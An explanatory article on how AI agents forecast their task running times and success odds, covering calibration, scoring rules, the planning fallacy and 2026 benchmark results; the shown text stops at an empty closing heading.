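# How AI agents should tell users how long a task will take and how likely it is to succeed

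## What does an estimate of time and success say, and when is it a good one?

AI agents are language models that carry out a task over many steps, using tools such as a browser, a file editor or a command line. An agent's harness is the software that gives the model those tools and runs its steps (Claude Code and Codex are two common ones). A run is one attempt at a task, from the instruction to when the agent stops. Runs often last minutes and sometimes hours. Most users do something else in the meantime, so they want a forecast of when the run will end and whether the result will be right.

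A programmer gives a coding agent a bug report, and the agent replies "about 15 minutes, should work". This reply is hard to check afterwards, though nobody would mind it from a colleague. If the agent stops after 12 minutes with a fix that breaks something else, the time estimate was right, but the programmer still has a bug. If the agent delivers a working fix after 25 minutes, it's unclear whether that counts as "about 15". The programmer can't check "should work" in either case, because it is compatible with any outcome.

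### Finishing and succeeding

The reply runs three events together: the run ends within 15 minutes; the result is correct, whenever it comes; a correct result arrives within 15 minutes. Suppose the harness has kept a log of 20 runs on similar bugs. (The figures are invented.)

| | Within 15 minutes | Later | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct result | 13 | 3 | 16 |
| Wrong result | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Total | 15 | 5 | 20 |

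Based on this record, the run has a 75% chance (15 in 20) of ending within 15 minutes, an 80% chance (16 in 20) of producing a correct result at any time, and a 65% chance (13 in 20) of producing a correct result within 15 minutes. A programmer with a release in 15 minutes needs the 65% figure, but if the programmer is leaving for the night, the 80% figure is the relevant one because the run has time to finish.

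The user also cannot work out the 65% from the other two figures. Multiplying 75% by 80% gives 60%, which would be right only if slow runs succeeded as often as fast ones. Here, 13 of the 15 fast runs were correct (87%), but only 3 of the 5 slow ones were (60%). So a run that is still going at minute 15 is less likely to succeed than it was at the start.

Benchmarks that time agents also distinguish time from success. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) used a timer outside the agent's reach to measure from the delivery of the task to the end of the session, and graded the result separately. The three agents in its main experiments had median running times of 6 to 13 minutes when they could stop whenever they liked, so the programmer's 15 minutes is a realistic scale.

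An estimate of success also depends on how success is judged, and that judgment can be wrong. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks. Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, including some wrong answer keys. On the 26 sound tasks, the agents' stated confidence matched their results noticeably better. An agent that states high odds and solves the task will look overconfident if the answer key is wrong. An estimate of "80%" also means little until the agent and the user agree on what counts as success. For the programmer's bug, "correct" might mean that the existing tests pass or that the customer stops complaining, and the odds of those two can differ a lot.

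Twenty runs is also a small sample. If 13 of the 20 gave a correct result in time, the usual 95% confidence interval for the underlying rate is about 43% to 82%, so the log supports "more likely than not" better than it supports "65%".

### Number, range, odds or latest time

The running times of the same 20 runs, in minutes and sorted, were 4, 5, 6, 6, 7, 7, 8, 9, 9, 10, 10, 11, 12, 13, 14, 18, 24, 32, 50 and 105. Most are short and a few are very long, which is common for work that can go wrong partway through. Even a single task has no fixed running time. Rabanser and colleagues ran each of their tasks five times, with the model's sampling randomness switched off where the provider allowed it, and the amount of computing still varied widely from run to run.

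An agent could answer from this log in several ways.

- A single number: "10 minutes."
- A range: "between 6 and 32 minutes, with 80% confidence." That leaves out two runs at the bottom and two at the top.
- A probability: "75% that I'll be finished in 15 minutes."
- A latest time: "finished within 32 minutes, nine times out of ten." This is the 90th percentile, the time by which 90% of runs have ended.

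All four estimates describe the same 20 runs. The single number is the least informative, because the user can't tell whether it is the median, the mean or the 90th percentile. The median, with half the runs on either side, is 10 minutes. The mean is 18 minutes, and 16 of the 20 runs had ended by then. The 90th percentile is 32 minutes.

The mean and median differ because the longest runs raise the mean, while the median depends only on the middle run. If the 105-minute run had stopped at 45 minutes, the mean would have dropped from 18 to 15 minutes, but the median and the 90th percentile would not have changed.

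The mean is still useful for planning a series of tasks. A user who queues 20 such tasks one after another will wait 360 minutes, which is 20 times the mean, while a plan based on the median would have allowed only 200. For a single task, the median better describes the typical wait. A user with a train to catch needs a high percentile rather than either of these, and which percentile to quote depends on how bad it would be to be late. The "about 15 minutes" in the opening example happens to be the 75th percentile of this log, but the programmer can't tell that from the wording.

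### Calibration, discrimination and coverage

One run cannot show that an 80% estimate of success was wrong, because a task with an 80% chance of success fails one time in five. Only many forecasts together can show whether such estimates are wrong, and they can be checked for separate properties.

Calibration means that stated probabilities match how often the predicted outcomes happen. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of 100 predictions, each made with a confidence of 0.8, of which a calibrated model should get 80 right. Discrimination means giving higher probabilities of success to the tasks that succeed than to the tasks that fail. Researchers often measure it by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen success was given a higher probability than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. AUROC is 0.5 for random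 guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking.

An agent's estimates can be well calibrated without distinguishing the tasks it will get right from those it will get wrong. Suppose two agents each attempt 100 tasks of the same kind and get 80 right. Agent A states an 80% chance of success for every task. Agent B states 95% for 80 of the tasks, of which 76 succeed, and 20% for the other 20, of which 4 succeed. Both are perfectly calibrated, but A's AUROC is 0.5 and B's is about 0.88.

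If the programmer has time to check only 20 of the 100 results by hand, with agent B she checks the tasks marked 20% and catches 16 of the 20 failures. With agent A she has to pick 20 at random, and catches 4 on average. Agent A's number is accurate and helps her decide whether to use the agent at all, but it doesn't help her choose between tasks.

Weather forecasters call agent A's method climatology, which means quoting the long-run frequency for the date and place. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, note that such forecasts are calibrated by construction but often lack sharpness, which is how concentrated a forecast is. They say forecasters should aim to be as sharp as possible while staying calibrated.

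Real data include a case close to agent A. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked agents for their odds of success on 100 coding tasks. When a GPT-5.2-Codex agent reviewed finished fixes, its odds were far too high. A standard statistical rescaling reduced the average gap between odds and outcomes to 0.01, but the AUROC before rescaling was only 0.58, and a rescaling that keeps the tasks in the same order cannot raise it. The rescaling was probably fitted and tested on the same tasks, because with 100 fresh tasks, luck alone would usually leave a gap of around 0.04. Either way, it is easier to correct the overall level of the odds than to make them separate likely successes from likely failures. Among the newer models that Rabanser and colleagues tested, calibration had improved noticeably, but discrimination on GAIA, a set of general-assistant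 tasks, had not.

Coverage is the counterpart of calibration for ranges. It is the share of cases in which the true value falls inside the stated range, so an agent's 80% ranges should contain the actual running time 80% of the time. Coverage is even easier to fake than calibration. An agent could get 80% coverage by answering "between zero minutes and a year" on four tasks out of five and "exactly three seconds" on the fifth.

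### Scoring the odds

A developer therefore needs a score that improves when the odds are both calibrated and discriminating, and that an agent cannot improve by misstating them. The oldest such score comes from Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950), he complained that forecasters were "playing the system" by predicting whatever scored well instead of what they expected.

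His score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and what happened, counting success as 1 and failure as 0. Lower is better. An agent that states 80% scores (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04 if it succeeds and (0 − 0.8)² = 0.64 if it fails. Agent A, with 80 successes and 20 failures, therefore averages 0.16. Agent B averages 0.07, and the whole difference comes from discrimination.

Brier's example was a set of ten rain forecasts, and it rained on three of the ten occasions. The forecasts scored 0.19, while forecasting 30% every time would have scored 0.42. Brier added up the squared errors for both rain and no rain, which doubles the score, so the figures are 0.095 and 0.21 in the form used today.

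The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the probability it actually holds. The proof takes one line. If the forecaster's real odds are *q* and it states *p*, the expected score is

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)².

The first term on the right depends only on how uncertain the task is. The second penalizes any difference between the stated odds and the real ones, and is zero only when they are equal. The rule is *strictly* proper because stating any other odds gives a worse expected score. If an agent's real odds are 70%, its expected score is 0.21 if it states 70%, 0.25 if it states 90%, and 0.30 if it states 100%.

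Not every scoring rule rewards honest estimates. If the score is the plain distance between the stated probability and the outcome, rather than the squared distance, an agent that believes it has a 70% chance of success expects a penalty of 0.42 for stating 70%, 0.34 for stating 90% and 0.30 for stating 100%. It does best by claiming certainty, so a developer who trained agents on that score would be teaching them to overstate their confidence. A proper scoring rule rewards agents for reporting what they believe, but an agent that is badly mistaken about its odds can report them faithfully and still score badly.

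Papers on language models more often lead with the expected calibration error, or ECE. As Guo and colleagues set it out, the analyst sorts the forecasts into bins by stated confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and actual success rate in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of forecasts in it. Suppose that in the 20-run log the agent had stated 95% on ten runs, of which 9 were correct, and 90% on the other ten, of which 7 were correct. The gaps are 5 and 20 percentage points, and with half the runs in each bin the ECE is 0.125. (Small bins are noisy: an agent whose 90% is exactly right will still see 7 or fewer successes in ten about 7% of the time.)

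ECE is easy to read and shows where the odds go wrong, but it is a poor target because it isn't proper. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (Hartline, Hu and Wu, 2025) gives an example in which an honest forecaster gets a worse ECE than one that always states 50%. Suppose the true odds of many tasks are spread evenly between one third and two thirds. The forecaster that always states 50% has an ECE that shrinks towards zero as tasks accumulate. The one that states the exact true odds of every task has an ECE of at least one third, because each forecast is different and so has its own bin, where the single outcome, 0 or 1, is at least one third away from the forecast. Wider bins reduce this penalty but don't remove the incentive to misstate the odds, because under the calibration measures in use at the time, replacing all the forecasts with their average never makes the score worse.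 The Brier score, where lower is better, correctly favours the honest forecaster, at about 0.241 compared with 0.250 for the constant one.

Hartline and colleagues also built a calibration measure that does reward honesty. It splits the forecasts into two bins at a random threshold, squares the total gap between forecasts and outcomes in each bin, and averages over all thresholds. This measure is truthful when a batch of forecasts is assessed together, but agents get their tasks one after another and may know how earlier ones turned out. *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* (2026) proves that in this sequential setting, a measure can be at most approximately truthful if it meets the basic requirements of a calibration measure, roughly that it tends to zero for calibrated forecasters and not for miscalibrated ones. The Brier score can be exactly truthful because it doesn't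 meet the first requirement; agent A is perfectly calibrated and still scores 0.16. So it makes sense to compare or train agents on the Brier score, and to use ECE to see what is wrong with a particular agent.

### Scoring the times

When an agent gives a single number for how long a task will take, the best number depends on how the developer scores it. If the score is average absolute error, the best estimate is the median, and the agent will be late about half the time. If the score is squared error, the best estimate is the mean. For estimates of the latest finish time, Gneiting and Raftery discuss a score that weighs late and early minutes differently. If each minute late counts nine times as much as each minute early, the best estimate is the 90th percentile.

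The standard way to score a range is the interval score. *Beyond Conformal Predictors* (2024) uses a form in which lower is better. The score is the width of the range, plus a penalty if the true value falls outside it. The penalty is 2/α times the distance of the miss, where α is the share of misses that the range allows for. An 80% range has α = 0.2, so each minute outside the range adds 10 to the score.

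The range of 6 to 32 minutes from the log is 26 minutes wide, so a 20-minute run, which falls inside it, scores 26. A 50-minute run misses by 18 minutes and scores 26 + 10 × 18 = 206. Over all 20 runs the range averages 73, and no other fixed range has a lower average on this log. A range of 8 to 12 minutes looks more confident but averages 96.5, because the long runs fall far outside it. A range of 1 to 120 minutes contains every run but averages 119 because of its width. The score is also proper, so an agent does best by giving an 80% range that it actually expects one run in ten to fall below and one in ten to fall above.

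Gneiting and Raftery used a simulation to check how much coverage alone can miss. They generated an artificial series whose uncertainty grows and shrinks from step to step, then used each of three methods to make 100,000 forecasts, each giving a 95% range. The first method widened and narrowed its range with the current uncertainty. The second gave the same range every time, as agent A might. The third gave ranges with the smallest average width compatible with 95% coverage.

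| Method | Coverage | Average width | Interval score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the uncertainty | 95.01% | 4.00 | 9.55 |
| Same range every time | 95.08% | 5.45 | 16.09 |
| Smallest average width | 94.98% | 3.79 | 10.64 |

The three score the same on coverage, and the last one scores best on width because it shrinks its range to a single point when the series is hardest to predict. For an agent, this would mean promising "exactly 40 minutes" on the task whose running time is most uncertain.

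## Why do people underestimate how long their own tasks will take?

People usually underestimate how long their own work will take. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky named this tendency the planning fallacy in *Intuitive Prediction* (1977), a report for the US military's research agency that became a journal paper in 1979. They observed that scientists and writers underestimate how long a project will take even when they have often missed their own schedules before.

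Kahneman and Tversky distinguished two ways of making a forecast. A planner who takes the inside view (they called it the "internal approach") thinks through the steps of the task at hand and what might go wrong. A planner who takes the outside view looks at how long similar tasks usually take. Kahneman and Tversky argued that people rely mostly on the inside view, and that it makes their estimates too short.

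Kahneman and Tversky give the example of a building, which opens on time only if the materials arrive, nobody strikes and the weather stays normal. Each problem is unlikely, but it is quite likely that at least one will occur. If a plan has ten independent steps and each has a 95% chance of going as planned, all ten do so only about 60% of the time. They added that a planner who allows extra time for delays rarely allows enough, because the first estimate acts as an anchor.

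### Students and their deadlines

The first thorough test came 15 years later. In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994) asked 37 psychology students when they would hand in their final-year theses. Each student gave a best guess, a date assuming everything went as well as possible, and a date assuming everything went as badly as possible.

| Prediction | Average | Students who finished in time |
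|---|---|---|
| Best guess | 33.9 days | 30% |
| Best case | 27.4 days | 11% |
| Worst case | 48.6 days | 49% |

The 33 students who finished during the study took 55.5 days on average, and the other four still hadn't finished two semesters later. About half the students missed even their worst-case date. The worst-case dates were less biased than the best guesses but no more accurate, because more students finished before them. They were off by 23.2 days on average, compared with 22.6 for the best guesses. Still, the best guesses had a correlation of 0.77 with the actual times, so students who expected to take longer generally did.

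A second study covered everyday tasks such as writing an essay or fixing a bicycle. Students expected to finish their school projects in 5.8 days but took 10.7. On average, they were 74% confident of meeting their predictions, but they met 37% of them. Students who knew that the researchers would check their accuracy were just as optimistic as the rest.

Buehler and colleagues had students think aloud into a tape recorder while predicting when they would finish an assignment. Plans for the assignment made up 71% of the recorded thoughts, past experience 7% (most of it about earlier successes), and possible obstacles 3%, which fits the inside view. However, students who finished on time did not mention the past significantly more often than those who were late, though so few mentioned it that the study could hardly have detected a benefit from doing so.

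The next experiment therefore had some students think about the past first. All 123 participants had to complete a computer tutorial within one or two weeks. One group only predicted when they would finish. Another first recalled how close to the deadline they had finished similar assignments. A third group also recalled this, then worked out when they would finish the tutorial if they followed their usual pattern, and described how that might happen.

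| Group | Predicted | Actual | Average miss | Finished in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 5.5 days | 6.8 days | 1.8 days | 29% |
| Recalled the past | 5.3 days | 6.3 days | 2.0 days | 38% |
| Connected the past to this task | 7.0 days | 7.0 days | 1.9 days | 60% |

People who recalled past assignments still underestimated how long the present one would take by about as much. Connecting those past assignments to the present one removed the bias, because overestimates and underestimates now cancelled out, but predictions were still off by the same amount on average.

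The tutorial took only about an hour, so an error of more than a day came mostly from misjudging when students would do the work, rather than how long it would take. In the study of everyday tasks, too, students' finish dates correlated strongly with their deadlines (0.82), while their predictions correlated only weakly with those deadlines (0.23).

In the last study, 123 new participants predicted when students from the prediction-only group would finish the tutorial. These observers knew the student's own prediction, and most also saw the student's record with earlier assignments. They predicted 8.5 days on average, which was 1.7 days too late, whereas the students' own predictions were 1.3 days too early. Nearly half the observers mentioned the student's past, compared with 2% of the students. But observers who saw only the student's plans also predicted too late a date, so the use of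 past records can't be the whole explanation. The observers were no more accurate than the students, missing by 2.7 days on average compared with the students' 1.8.

### Plans, wishes and memories

Another explanation is that people enjoy believing a task will be easy. *An Economic Model of the Planning Fallacy* proposes that this pleasure outweighs the average harm from planning badly. If so, the bias should respond to incentives. In the existing experiments the paper draws on, paying people for accurate predictions reduced the bias, while paying them to finish quickly made it worse. People may also be optimistic because they want to impress others. Pezzo, Pezzo and Stone found in 2006 that the optimism disappeared when people made their predictions anonymously. Kahneman and Tversky noted, however, that planners often underestimate even when they are penalized for it. Both views can be right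 if incentives shrink the bias without removing it.

In 2005, Roy, Christenfeld and McKenzie proposed instead that people do consult their memories of past tasks, but remember the tasks as shorter than they were. Roy and Christenfeld tested this by asking students to fold three origami rabbits. Students who estimated the time beforehand, with no experience of the task, guessed a median of 20 minutes and took 11. Those who estimated it afterwards remembered 10 minutes but had taken 13.5. In a larger experiment with 544 students, as students gained practice, their predictions for folding three more rabbits shifted from too long towards too short.

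These results suggest that the inside view is not a complete explanation. Students who had practised folding paper still underestimated how long it would take, even though a laboratory leaves little room for interruptions. If people underestimate because they treat each task as unique, their predictions should be most optimistic for unfamiliar tasks, but here those predictions were the most pessimistic.

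The memory account also suggests that replacing people's memories with measurements would improve their predictions. Roy, Mitten and Christenfeld tested this in three experiments in *Correcting Memory Improves Accuracy of Predicted Task Duration* (2008). In two, students learned how long they had taken on an earlier paper-counting or essay-writing task. In the third, people in places such as fast-food restaurants and video arcades learned how long a task had taken others on average. Predictions became more accurate in all three experiments, whereas recalling the past had not been enough to improve them in the tutorial experiment. However, the tutorial students predicted a completion date, which depended on when they started, while people in the memory experiments predicted minutes of work, which is closer to an agent's running time.

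Underestimates can occur even when no forecaster is optimistic, as Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen (2018) point out in *Time Predictions*. If a client picks the lowest of several bids, that bid will probably be too low even when the bids are right on average.

### Short tasks

The planning fallacy also doesn't apply to every task. Halkjelsvik, a psychologist, and Jørgensen, a software researcher, reviewed the experiments on predicted working time in *From Origami to Software Development* (2012). They reported that people are more likely to overestimate small tasks than large ones, or at least underestimate them less. In *Effect of task length on remembered and predicted duration*, Roy and Christenfeld (2008) looked at tasks lasting between 1 and 15 minutes. People tended to overestimate tasks shorter than about two minutes and underestimate longer ones, both when predicting and when remembering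 how long the tasks took.

Records from software companies seem to contradict this. Shape of Code's *What is known about software effort estimation in 2024* (2024) reports that in nearly all the datasets on short software tasks, people underestimate the shorter tasks and overestimate the longer ones.

Both patterns can appear in the same data, depending on whether the analyst groups tasks by actual time or by estimated time. Suppose a developer estimates two tasks at 10 minutes and two at 30, and in each pair one task takes 10 minutes and the other takes 30. The two tasks that took 10 minutes had an average estimate of 20, so short tasks look overestimated. But the two tasks estimated at 10 minutes took 20 on average, so short tasks look underestimated. This difference in grouping may explain some of the disagreement. Grouping by estimate is the useful method for someone waiting for a result,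 because only the estimate is available in advance.

### The outside view as a method

Kahneman and Tversky turned the outside view into a procedure with five steps:

1. Choose a reference class, meaning a set of similar past cases with known outcomes.
2. Find the average outcome in that class and how widely the outcomes vary.
3. Make an intuitive estimate for the case at hand.
4. Judge how well such estimates predict outcomes, expressed as a correlation. Without records, a forecaster can ask how often they would correctly pick the larger of two outcomes. If the answer is a share *s*, then 2*s* − 1 is a rough substitute for the correlation.
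5. Start from the class average and move towards the intuitive estimate, covering a share of the distance equal to that correlation.

In their example, an editor expects a book to sell 12,000 copies, while similar books sell 4,000 on average. The editor picks the better seller of two manuscripts 80% of the time, which gives a correlation of about 0.6 between predicted and actual sales. The corrected estimate is 4,000 + 0.6 × (12,000 − 4,000) = 8,800 copies.

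This formula corrects estimates that are too extreme, but it only partly corrects estimates that are consistently too low. Suppose the thesis students had known that theses like theirs took 55.5 days on average. With their correlation of 0.77, the formula would have raised their average prediction from 33.9 days only to about 39. To remove the rest of the bias, they would also have needed to know how far earlier students' predictions had fallen short. Kahneman and Tversky suggested the procedure but had not tested it systematically.

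They did suggest asking by what percentage a project will overrun, since overruns are easier to compare across projects than costs are. The planning researcher Bent Flyvbjerg and the consultancy COWI built a method on this idea for Britain's Department for Transport in 2004. Planners collect similar past projects, work out how far each one exceeded its forecast, and choose what risk of an overrun they will accept. They then add the corresponding percentage to the new forecast.

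The engineering firm Arup applied the method that year to a planned tram line in Edinburgh. The promoters' budget was £320 million, including a 25% reserve for overruns. Arup used the record of similar projects to calculate that the promoters would need a budget of £357 million for an even chance of staying within it, and £400 million for an 80% chance. It warned that even these figures were probably too low because the project was still at an early stage. The tram opened in 2014, three years late, at a cost of £628 million in 2004 prices. One overrun can't refute an 80% forecast, but this one shows how far a project can exceed the 80% figure.

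The main objection to the method is that somebody has to choose the class. Kahneman and Tversky's editor could compare a new book with the same author's earlier books, with books on the same subject, or with all novels. A broader class provides more data, but the cases may be less similar. *Planning for the planning fallacy* objects that the percentages vary by country, field and type of project, so a figure for single-span bridges won't help with a double-span bridge. It also warns that a contractor who expects a 25% addition can game the method by bidding 20% too low.

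The essay *Planning Fallacy* instead advises dropping the intuitive estimate, asking how long similar projects took, and ignoring everything special about the new one. For the thesis students, that would have meant predicting about 55 days for everyone. This would have removed the bias, but it would also have discarded the students' own estimates, which predicted quite well who would finish sooner. The intuitive estimate is worth keeping when it shows which tasks will take longer, provided the planner also corrects for how far off the estimates are on average.

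### Splitting a task into parts

A planner with no record of similar tasks can still list the parts of the current one. In *If You Don't Want to Be Late, Enumerate* (2004), Kruger and Evans found that people predict longer times when they do this. For example, people who first listed everyone they had to buy Christmas presents for expected their shopping to take longer. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen describe a similar effect for formatting a document: the average prediction rose from 8.5 to 13 minutes when people were reminded of details such as italics and special characters. In another study they cite, the average underestimate was 10% for projects that used checklists and 38% for those that didn't.

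Estimating each part of a task separately and adding up the results also tends to give a longer total, which helps only if the original estimate was too short. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen report two experiments with office tasks that show this. In the first, people overestimated by 2% and 5% when they judged the tasks together, and by 9% and 10% when they judged them separately. In the second, people underestimated by 13% and 26% when they judged the tasks together, and by 0% and 8% when they judged them separately.

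A list of parts can also leave out one that nobody foresaw, and a detailed plan can make people more optimistic about when they will finish, because they picture every step going smoothly. The estimates for the parts need to be means, because medians usually add up to too short a total, as they did for the queue of 20 tasks.

### From people to language models

A language model learns from text that people wrote, including many of their estimates of how long tasks will take. It would inherit the planning fallacy from this text only if those estimates were too short and the model reproduced them instead of the durations that people report afterwards. Human writing contains both estimates and reported durations, along with many complaints about projects that ran late.

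Some of the human causes may have counterparts in agents. Many agents write a plan before they start, and an estimate based on that plan could easily leave out failed tests and second attempts. Even without wishful thinking, an agent could also be biased towards short estimates if human raters preferred them during training and the model learned to supply them.

Other causes are less likely to apply to agents. An agent usually starts a task as soon as it receives it, so it avoids the delay that explains most of the students' error in the tutorial experiment. Unless the harness supplies a log, an agent also typically has no memory of how long its earlier runs took. It is then in a similar position to the students who had never folded an origami rabbit, who overestimated the time they would need.

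Most estimates in human writing also describe how long a person would take. Suppose a programmer estimates one hour for a bug fix that actually takes them two, and an agent could do it in ten minutes. If the agent repeated the programmer's estimate, it would be copying a figure shortened by the planning fallacy, but that figure would still be six times as long as the agent needs.

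## How accurately do agents predict their own running time?

In tests published in 2026, AI agents usually overestimated how long their runs would take, the opposite of the planning fallacy. Forecasts by recent coding agents were typically off by a factor of about three, and a large minority were too short.

### What a model has to go on

A language model's training data includes a lot about how long tasks take people, and a harness can give the model the current time. But as Garikaparthi (2026) points out in *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, the model has no access to its own generation speed or to the time that passes while it generates. Generating 200 tokens of code (tokens are the word fragments that a model reads and writes) might take 4 seconds on a data-centre chip, 8 over a network connection and 20 on a home computer. A model's name and version alone don't determine its speed, because some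 providers sell the same model at several speeds.

Generation also takes up less than half of the wait. *AgentCgroup* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) timed Claude Code on 144 runs of software tasks with two different models. Generation took 40–45% of the time, tools such as test programs took 13–24%, and starting up the agent and its isolated workspace took the rest. An agent that runs directly on the user's computer probably starts faster. In most runs, the agent ran the same test command at least three times in a row, and it could hardly have known beforehand how many attempts it would need.

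How long a task takes a person is a weak substitute for these missing facts. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026), agents worked on 500 real software issues that experts had rated by how long a developer would need. The rank correlation between these ratings and the tokens agents used was only 0.32. Of the issues rated at more than an hour, 11% took fewer tokens than the average issue rated at under 15 minutes.

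### Tasks that take seconds

Garikaparthi gave four models 68 short tasks, such as summarizing a document or writing a sorting program. Each model estimated how many seconds a task would take and then did it. The tasks usually took between 1 and 90 seconds.

| Model | Median ratio of estimate to actual time | Correlation between estimate and actual time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 6.11 | 0.55 |
| GPT-4o | 3.60 | 0.35 |
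| Qwen3-8B | 0.78 | 0.18 |
| OLMo3-7B | 0.55 | −0.06 |

The two OpenAI models' estimates were several times too long, but they correlated somewhat with the actual running times. The two small open models' estimates were closer at the median, but their correlations with the actual times were too weak to distinguish from zero.

GPT-5's median estimate was 7.8 times too long when it was set to minimal reasoning effort and 3.8 times too long at high effort. Garikaparthi attributes the smaller error at high effort to the extra reasoning time, which brings the actual time closer to the estimate. In another test, after GPT-5 learned how far off one of its estimates had been, its average overestimate on the next tasks fell from 13.2 times to 2.3 times. The tasks before and after the feedback were different, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

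Estimates that are all six times too long would still help a user decide which task to start first, if they rank the tasks correctly. In randomly chosen pairs of tasks, the models picked the longer one almost every time. But one task in such a pair often took two to four times as long as the other, and a rule like "code takes longer than summaries" was often enough to identify it. Garikaparthi therefore assembled 26 harder pairs, in which the two tasks took similar times or the one that looked harder was quicker. On these pairs, the models scored between 46% and 58%, compared with 50% for guessing.

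GPT-5 did worst on the 11 pairs in which the harder-looking task was quicker, getting only 2 right. Random guessing would get 2 or fewer right 3.3% of the time, but with four models tested, the chance that at least one would score that low by luck is about 12%. GPT-5 may well judge duration by how hard a task looks, but 11 pairs chosen to make that rule fail are weak evidence that it does.

The models' estimates of their running time were also poor after they had finished a task. GPT-4o estimated 42 seconds for tasks that took about 8 seconds, and GPT-5 estimated 32 seconds for tasks that took about 19.

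Garikaparthi also tried six tasks that required tools, such as building a web page or debugging a project. GPT-5 completed each of them in 41 to 75 seconds, after estimating that they would take 6 to 26 times as long. GPT-4o stopped within 12 seconds on two tasks, which it had also expected to take much longer. Its other four runs lasted just over ten minutes each, probably because they hit a time limit, and it had underestimated three of them. Afterwards, it estimated that each of the four had taken about half a minute or less. An agent that overestimates routine work can still greatly underestimate the runs that get stuck, which keep users waiting longest.

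### Tasks that take minutes or hours

Ofengenden and Andriushchenko tested newer agents on longer work. Their 222 tasks come from 18 benchmarks and range from multiple-choice science questions to software projects and automated research. The agents were Anthropic's Fable 5.1 in Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra in Codex, all at maximum reasoning effort. In one session, the agent read the task and estimated how many minutes it would need. In a separate session, it did the task with no time limit. Using separate sessions matters because an agent that has just given an estimate might work faster or slower to match it.

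| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts that were too high | 83% | 66% | 63% |
| Median forecast | 15 min | 15 min | 15 min |
| Median running time | 6 min | 10 min | 13 min |
| Average overestimate | about 3× | 1.4× | 1.3× |
| Typical miss in either direction | 3.8× | 2.9× | 2.6× |
| Slope | 0.89 | 1.12 | 0.89 |

The typical miss is the geometric mean of the ratio between forecast and actual running time, with the larger always divided by the smaller. If the typical miss is 2.6, a 10-minute run might get a forecast of 26 minutes or just under 4 minutes.

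The slope shows whether an agent's forecasts respond to the length of the task. It is the β in the fitted line

log(forecast) = α + β · log(running time).

If β is 1, forecasts grow in proportion to running times, even if every forecast is three times too long, and if β is 0, the agent makes the same forecast for every task. When a task takes ten times as long, its forecast is about 7.8 times as long at a slope of 0.89 and about 13 times as long at 1.12. All three slopes are close to 1, so Sol's large error comes mainly from overestimating short and long tasks alike.

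Dividing all of Sol's forecasts by three would remove this bias. If Sol's errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, its typical miss would fall from 3.8 to about 2.6. The same kind of correction would barely help Fable, whose typical miss would fall from 2.6 to about 2.5, or Astra, whose typical miss would fall from 2.9 to about 2.8. Most of their error comes from forecasting too long for some tasks and too short for others.

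These agents' estimates were closer than GPT-5's were on Garikaparthi's tasks, but that doesn't show that newer models are better at predicting their own running time. The newer agents worked on longer tasks and at maximum effort, and GPT-5's estimates also looked better at high effort. At lower effort settings, the newer agents would probably finish sooner, and their overestimates could be larger.

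### A standard guess of an hour and a half

In an earlier study, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko found that agents' forecasts hardly varied from task to task. They used ProgramBench, in which an agent receives a compiled program with its documentation and has to write new source code that behaves the same way. Opus 4.8 in Claude Code and GPT-5.5 in Codex had to estimate their running time before starting, and both forecast roughly an hour and a half for most tasks.

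| | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Average forecast | 99 min | 72 min |
| Average running time | 85 min | 17.5 min |
| Forecasts within a factor of 1.5 | 64% | 1% |
| Slope | 0.24 | 0.19 |

Opus and GPT-5.5 gave similar estimates of their running times. On average, Opus looks well calibrated and GPT-5.5 very poorly calibrated, but only because Opus happened to work for about as long as it estimated. On runs under 25 minutes, Opus overestimated as badly as GPT-5.5 did on the same tasks.

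The later slopes near 1 may reflect better models or a more varied set of tasks, and a single slope across all the tasks can't show which. All ProgramBench tasks are the same kind of job, while the 222 later tasks range from questions that take under a minute to projects that take hours. An agent can get a slope near 1 on such a mixture just by distinguishing quiz questions from software projects. It might still be unable to tell which of two software projects will take longer, just as the models in Garikaparthi's experiment could order random pairs but not hard ones.

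Giving agents more information about the task did not consistently reduce their forecasting error either. In another ProgramBench study, Opus 5 and Sol made forecasts from the task description alone, from the description and the documentation, or after trying things out in a workspace. Sol's forecasts were already too long, and they became longer with the extra information. People also give longer estimates after listing the parts of a task, but their estimates are usually too short to begin with.

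### Whose time is the agent estimating?

Ofengenden and Andriushchenko tested whether agents simply repeat human durations when they estimate their own running time. In 4,100 short sessions, they asked Fable 5 and Sol how long a task would take "you", "a frontier AI agent" or "a skilled human professional". If the agents were repeating human durations, their estimates should be the same for all three.

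The estimates depended on who the prompt said would do the task. Fable's estimates for a human were about four times as long as those for itself, and Sol's were about three times as long. For rebuilding LuaJIT, a fast implementation of a programming language, Fable estimated 480 minutes for itself and 240,000 minutes for a human, which is about two years of full-time work. Both models also gave slightly shorter estimates for themselves than for other frontier agents. Replacing "complete" with "finish" in the prompt changed the estimates by about 10%.

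So the agents don't just quote the human figure. They predicted they would be about ten times faster than a person on long tasks, but no faster on short ones. Their forecasts in that period were also furthest off on short tasks. This would fit an agent that starts from the human time and shortens it too little for small tasks. Nobody has tested that directly, and the models' stated reasons help little, because when estimating their own time they listed the technical steps and never mentioned being an AI.

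### Telling elapsed time from clues

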